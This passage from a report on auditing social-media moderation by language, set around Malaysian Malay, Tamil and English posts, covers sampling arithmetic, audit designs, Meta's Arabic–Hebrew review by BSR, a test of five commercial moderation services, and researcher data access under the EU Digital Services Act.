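The auditor deliberately oversamples removed posts and suspicious posts that were left up, and so has to weight each result by its group's share of all posts on the platform. In this hypothetical month of Malay–English news, an independent classifier has sorted the posts that were left up into suspicious ones and the rest.

| Group | Posts on the platform | Posts labelled | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
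|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 200 wrong removals |
| Left up, suspicious | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 180 missed violations |
| Left up, the rest | 190,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Without weighting, the error rate would be 120 out of 2,500, or 4.8%. With weighting, it is 380 out of 200,000, or 0.19%. Precision is 80%, since 200 of the 1,000 removals were wrong, and the false-positive rate is about 0.1%.

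Recall is 82% if the platform caught 800 violations and missed only 180, but it could be as low as about 52%. Finding no violations in 1,000 posts does not prove that the other 190,000 contain none. As a rule of thumb, zero cases in a sample of n is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 ÷ n, here 0.3%, or up to 570 more missed violations. Labelling 10,000 posts from this group and still finding none would raise the lower limit on recall to about 77%. Measuring missed incitement therefore takes far more labelling than measuring wrongful removal.

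Auditors can also weight by views, so that a threat that reached a million people counts more than one that reached ten. It makes sense to publish both the weighted and unweighted results, along with the rule's wording and each language's sample size and margin of error. A separate result for Tamil is more useful than an average that includes Tamil, even if its margin of error is wide.

### Designs that need less access

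Only the platform has the removed posts and its own decisions, so outsiders often use other designs.

| Design | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform logs, with the posts | Precision, false-positive rate and recall on real posts | The platform has to cooperate, or a law has to force it |
| Tests of public moderation services | That service's errors on chosen texts | Large platforms may run different systems |
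| Paired posts | The effect of language when the meaning stays the same | No estimate of how common errors are |
| Functional tests | Which ability fails, such as handling quotations | Short, invented sentences |
| Newsroom logs | Removals, delays and restorations of known posts | No information about other people's threats |
| Test accounts | What the live platform does with a chosen post | Legal and ethical limits |

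Moderation logs are much less useful for an audit without the posts themselves. The eight largest social platforms sent about 630 million records of individual moderation decisions to the EU's public database for the second half of 2025, but these contain no text, and nobody can trace them to particular posts. Outsiders can count the decisions but can't tell which were right. The counts can also be inconsistent. According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions under its own rules in its transparency report, but only about 170,000 in the database. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts, so it could not supply figures by language.

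Paired posts, like those in the Tamil–English experiment described earlier, are the most efficient way to isolate the effect of language. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 harmless texts through a system, each in English and in a mixture of languages. The system flags 38 in both forms, 12 only in English and 30 only in the mixture, so it flags 5.0% in English and 6.8% in the mixture. Because the texts are the same, the 95% interval for the 1.8-point gap is 0.5 to 3.1 points, so mixing very probably made a difference. With two unrelated samples of 1,000 texts, the same rates would give an interval of −0.3 to 3.9 points, which includes zero.

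Newsrooms could start now by logging the text, language, picture and time of every post, and the notice, rule cited, appeal and outcome for every removal. A portal that runs the same story with the same photo on Malay, Chinese and English pages can compare how each version is moderated as a paired test. The main problem is small numbers. The busy newspaper in the earlier example would have only about 18 wrong removals a year, and chance alone could put the count anywhere from 11 to 28. Ten newsrooms that pooled their logs would have about 180, enough for rough comparisons between languages. Pooled logs could also have helped show whether language played a part in the medicine case.

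Posting from test accounts is the closest an auditor can come to observing the live system, but platforms usually ban fake accounts. Posting a real call to attack a temple could be a crime in Malaysia even as a test, and it could frighten or incite people. An ethical test can therefore use only harmless, truthful posts, so it measures over-removal but not missed threats. A new account with no followers may get different treatment from an established newspaper, and a platform may block a set of similar accounts for behaving like spammers. Small tests also cannot measure the error rate precisely, because errors are rare. If a platform removed none of 300 harmless posts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, ten times the ceiling that Meta reports.

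### Why restored posts do not measure accuracy

Appeal and restoration counts, which platforms often cite, can misrepresent how accuracy differs between languages because they depend on who appeals and how well the appeals system works. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in English and 1,000 in Tamil. If 30% of the English speakers appeal and 80% of them succeed, the platform restores 240 posts. If 5% of the Tamil speakers appeal and 40% of them succeed, it restores 20. The platform would appear to make twelve times as many mistakes in English as in Tamil, although it made the same number in both languages.

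A fall in restorations is just as hard to interpret, because the platform may be removing fewer posts by mistake or rejecting valid appeals more often. The removal of the Somali news page would have counted as correct for as long as its appeals kept failing.

The Oversight Board made the same distinction in its January 2026 decision on the Malaysian newspaper, described earlier. It added that Meta had not explained how it uses its counts of removals and restorations to improve enforcement. The Board wants better accuracy under the rule on restricted goods "across languages and regions", which would require measuring accuracy separately for each language and region.

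Meta appears to have the data needed for such an audit. When asked to check its accuracy in Arabic under the rule on dangerous organisations, Meta (2023) replied that it already had a "robust accuracy program" covering software and reviewers in all markets and policy areas. If that includes Malaysia, Meta could publish figures for Malaysian posts without setting up a new program.

Success rates at outside appeal bodies have the same weakness. Appeals Centre Europe independently settles disputes between users and platforms under EU law. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), it accepts cases about removed posts and pages, suspended accounts and harmful posts that platforms left up. In its first report, more than three-quarters of its decisions went against the platforms. But Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light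 on Social Media Mistakes* explains that this total includes cases users won by default because the platform never sent the post. People also bring only disputes they care about, so a platform could lose 75% of these cases and still be right about almost everything else.

### The review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation

The closest thing to a public audit by language is a review of Meta's decisions in Arabic and Hebrew during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. After the Oversight Board recommended an independent inquiry into whether Meta moderated the two languages without bias, Meta hired BSR, a sustainability and human rights consultancy. BSR's review, published in September 2022, drew on interviews with staff and affected people, Meta's internal data on cases in both languages, and individual removals and account restrictions.

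BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so threats in Hebrew were more likely to stay up. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the weeks before the crisis. BSR found unintentional bias but no evidence that Meta or its employees had intended to discriminate.

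Several of the causes that BSR suggested would apply to Malaysia too. The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate in the Palestinian dialect, partly because they learned from reviewers who misunderstood it. Meta may also have sent posts to Arabic speakers who didn't know the dialect. A contractor's employee copied names from an American sanctions list and added #AlAqsa to a blocklist, apparently because the sanctions list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. This hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from searches, much as a filter for *kling* could hide stories about the Kampung Kling Mosque.

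BSR's method could not measure accuracy because Meta had no data on how common violations were in Israel or Palestine, and so no benchmark for how many posts it should have removed. BSR itself says its findings should not be considered an audit. Errors per user also differ from errors per decision. Suppose software removes 100 posts per 1,000 Arabic-speaking users and 20 per 1,000 Hebrew-speaking users, and 90% of removals are correct in both languages. Arabic speakers would then suffer five times as many wrong removals per user, and a better Arabic model alone might not remove that disparity in harm.

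BSR made 21 recommendations, and by mid-2025 Meta counted 16 as fully implemented. Meta reported in 2023 that it had launched a Hebrew classifier, tightened control over blocklists and begun restricting Facebook profiles at the seventh strike instead of the second. In November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes sending it to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but its final update gives no error rates from before or after the change. A Malaysian equivalent would send a post in mixed Malay and Tamil to someone who reads both.

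Meta dropped two recommendations that would have helped outsiders check its work: tracking hate speech by target, such as Jews or Muslims, and giving users more detailed reasons for strikes. It cited limited resources and higher priorities.

Critics say the errors continued. In *Meta's Broken Promises*, Human Rights Watch (2023) used documented cases to identify a pattern of wrongful removals of peaceful posts supporting Palestinians, and partly blamed Meta's reliance on automation. Two years after the BSR review, ARTICLE 19 argued in *Israel and Palestine* that Meta still removed too much about Palestine and too little incitement in Hebrew. Collected cases can prove that a type of error occurs and show what it looks like, but not how often it occurs, because nobody collects the correct decisions in the same way.

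### An audit of five commercial services

Outsiders can test some moderation software because companies sell or give access to it. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services. They used four English collections, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the results for two of them, one of comments with open hate and one that concentrates on implied hate and stereotypes.

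| Service | Open hate: harmless texts flagged | Open hate: hateful texts missed | Implied hate: harmless texts flagged | Implied hate: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

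All five services missed more of the implied hate than of the open hate. Their flags would also be less accurate on real posts, where hate is rarer than in the test. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about 1% of Amazon's flags for open hate would be right, compared with 92% in the test.

The team also replaced one group's name with another's in neutral sentences, using 34 pairs of terms and changing nothing else. If the score changes, the group's name is affecting it. This test and an analysis of how much each word contributed to the score showed that the services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. The services also flagged too many posts that argued against hate. In one collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless. A Malaysian version of the test could put "Melayu", "Cina" and "India" in turn into "Menteri jumpa pemimpin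 komuniti ..." ("Minister meets leaders of the ... community").

Some errors came from the threshold rather than the model. On one collection of mostly machine-written hate, Perspective scored a hateful text above a harmless one about 83% of the time, yet it missed 75% of the hateful texts. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, which is why Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give better advice on setting thresholds. An audit of moderation in Malay or Tamil should report how well the system ranks harmful posts above harmless ones, as well as its errors at the current threshold.

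The design is easy to repeat. The team ran its first two experiments twice in 2024, a few months apart, and got consistent results. The audit did not cover mixed-language text or news, and the services may have changed since. A service's results also do not apply to Facebook or TikTok, which may use different models. They matter more to news sites that use such a service to moderate reader comments, as The New York Times has done with Perspective.

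### Who can get the data

According to Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, independent research has become harder since Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024. *HateDay* draws on a one-day collection of 375 million tweets from 2022, when academics still had free access.

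Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data already public on very large platforms if they are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Researchers at recognised institutions can also apply for non-public data, which an audit of removed posts would need. A national regulator vets the applicants and has 80 working days to send the platform a request or explain why it can't. The platform may ask for changes, but it cannot automatically refuse on commercial grounds alone, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

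This second route has been open since 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission has fined X after proceedings that partly concerned its failure to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached the same duty.

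The research must concern risks in the EU, such as risks to freedom of expression or elections. An audit of Malay posts in Malaysia would not qualify. A study of Tamil posts by people living in France or Germany might, and its results could apply in part to Malaysia if the platform uses the same classifier everywhere.

EU law also requires the largest platforms to have an outside audit every year. The company hires the auditor, and the rules on EUR-Lex require it to check its earlier contracts with the auditor for conflicts of interest. Auditors sometimes contradict their clients, and one rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. But according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), the audits judge whether companies meet their legal duties and do not establish whether users are safe. Scott and Jahangir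 tracked protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams across 12 services, but not accuracy by language.

The rules described earlier for Malaysia, Singapore, India and Nigeria deal with licences, deadlines, takedown orders and reports to regulators. Singapore's annual reports, for example, do not let a university team read the posts a platform removed. A true equivalent of Article 40 in any of these countries would have to cover removed posts and the reason for each removal, because outsiders can't collect either themselves.
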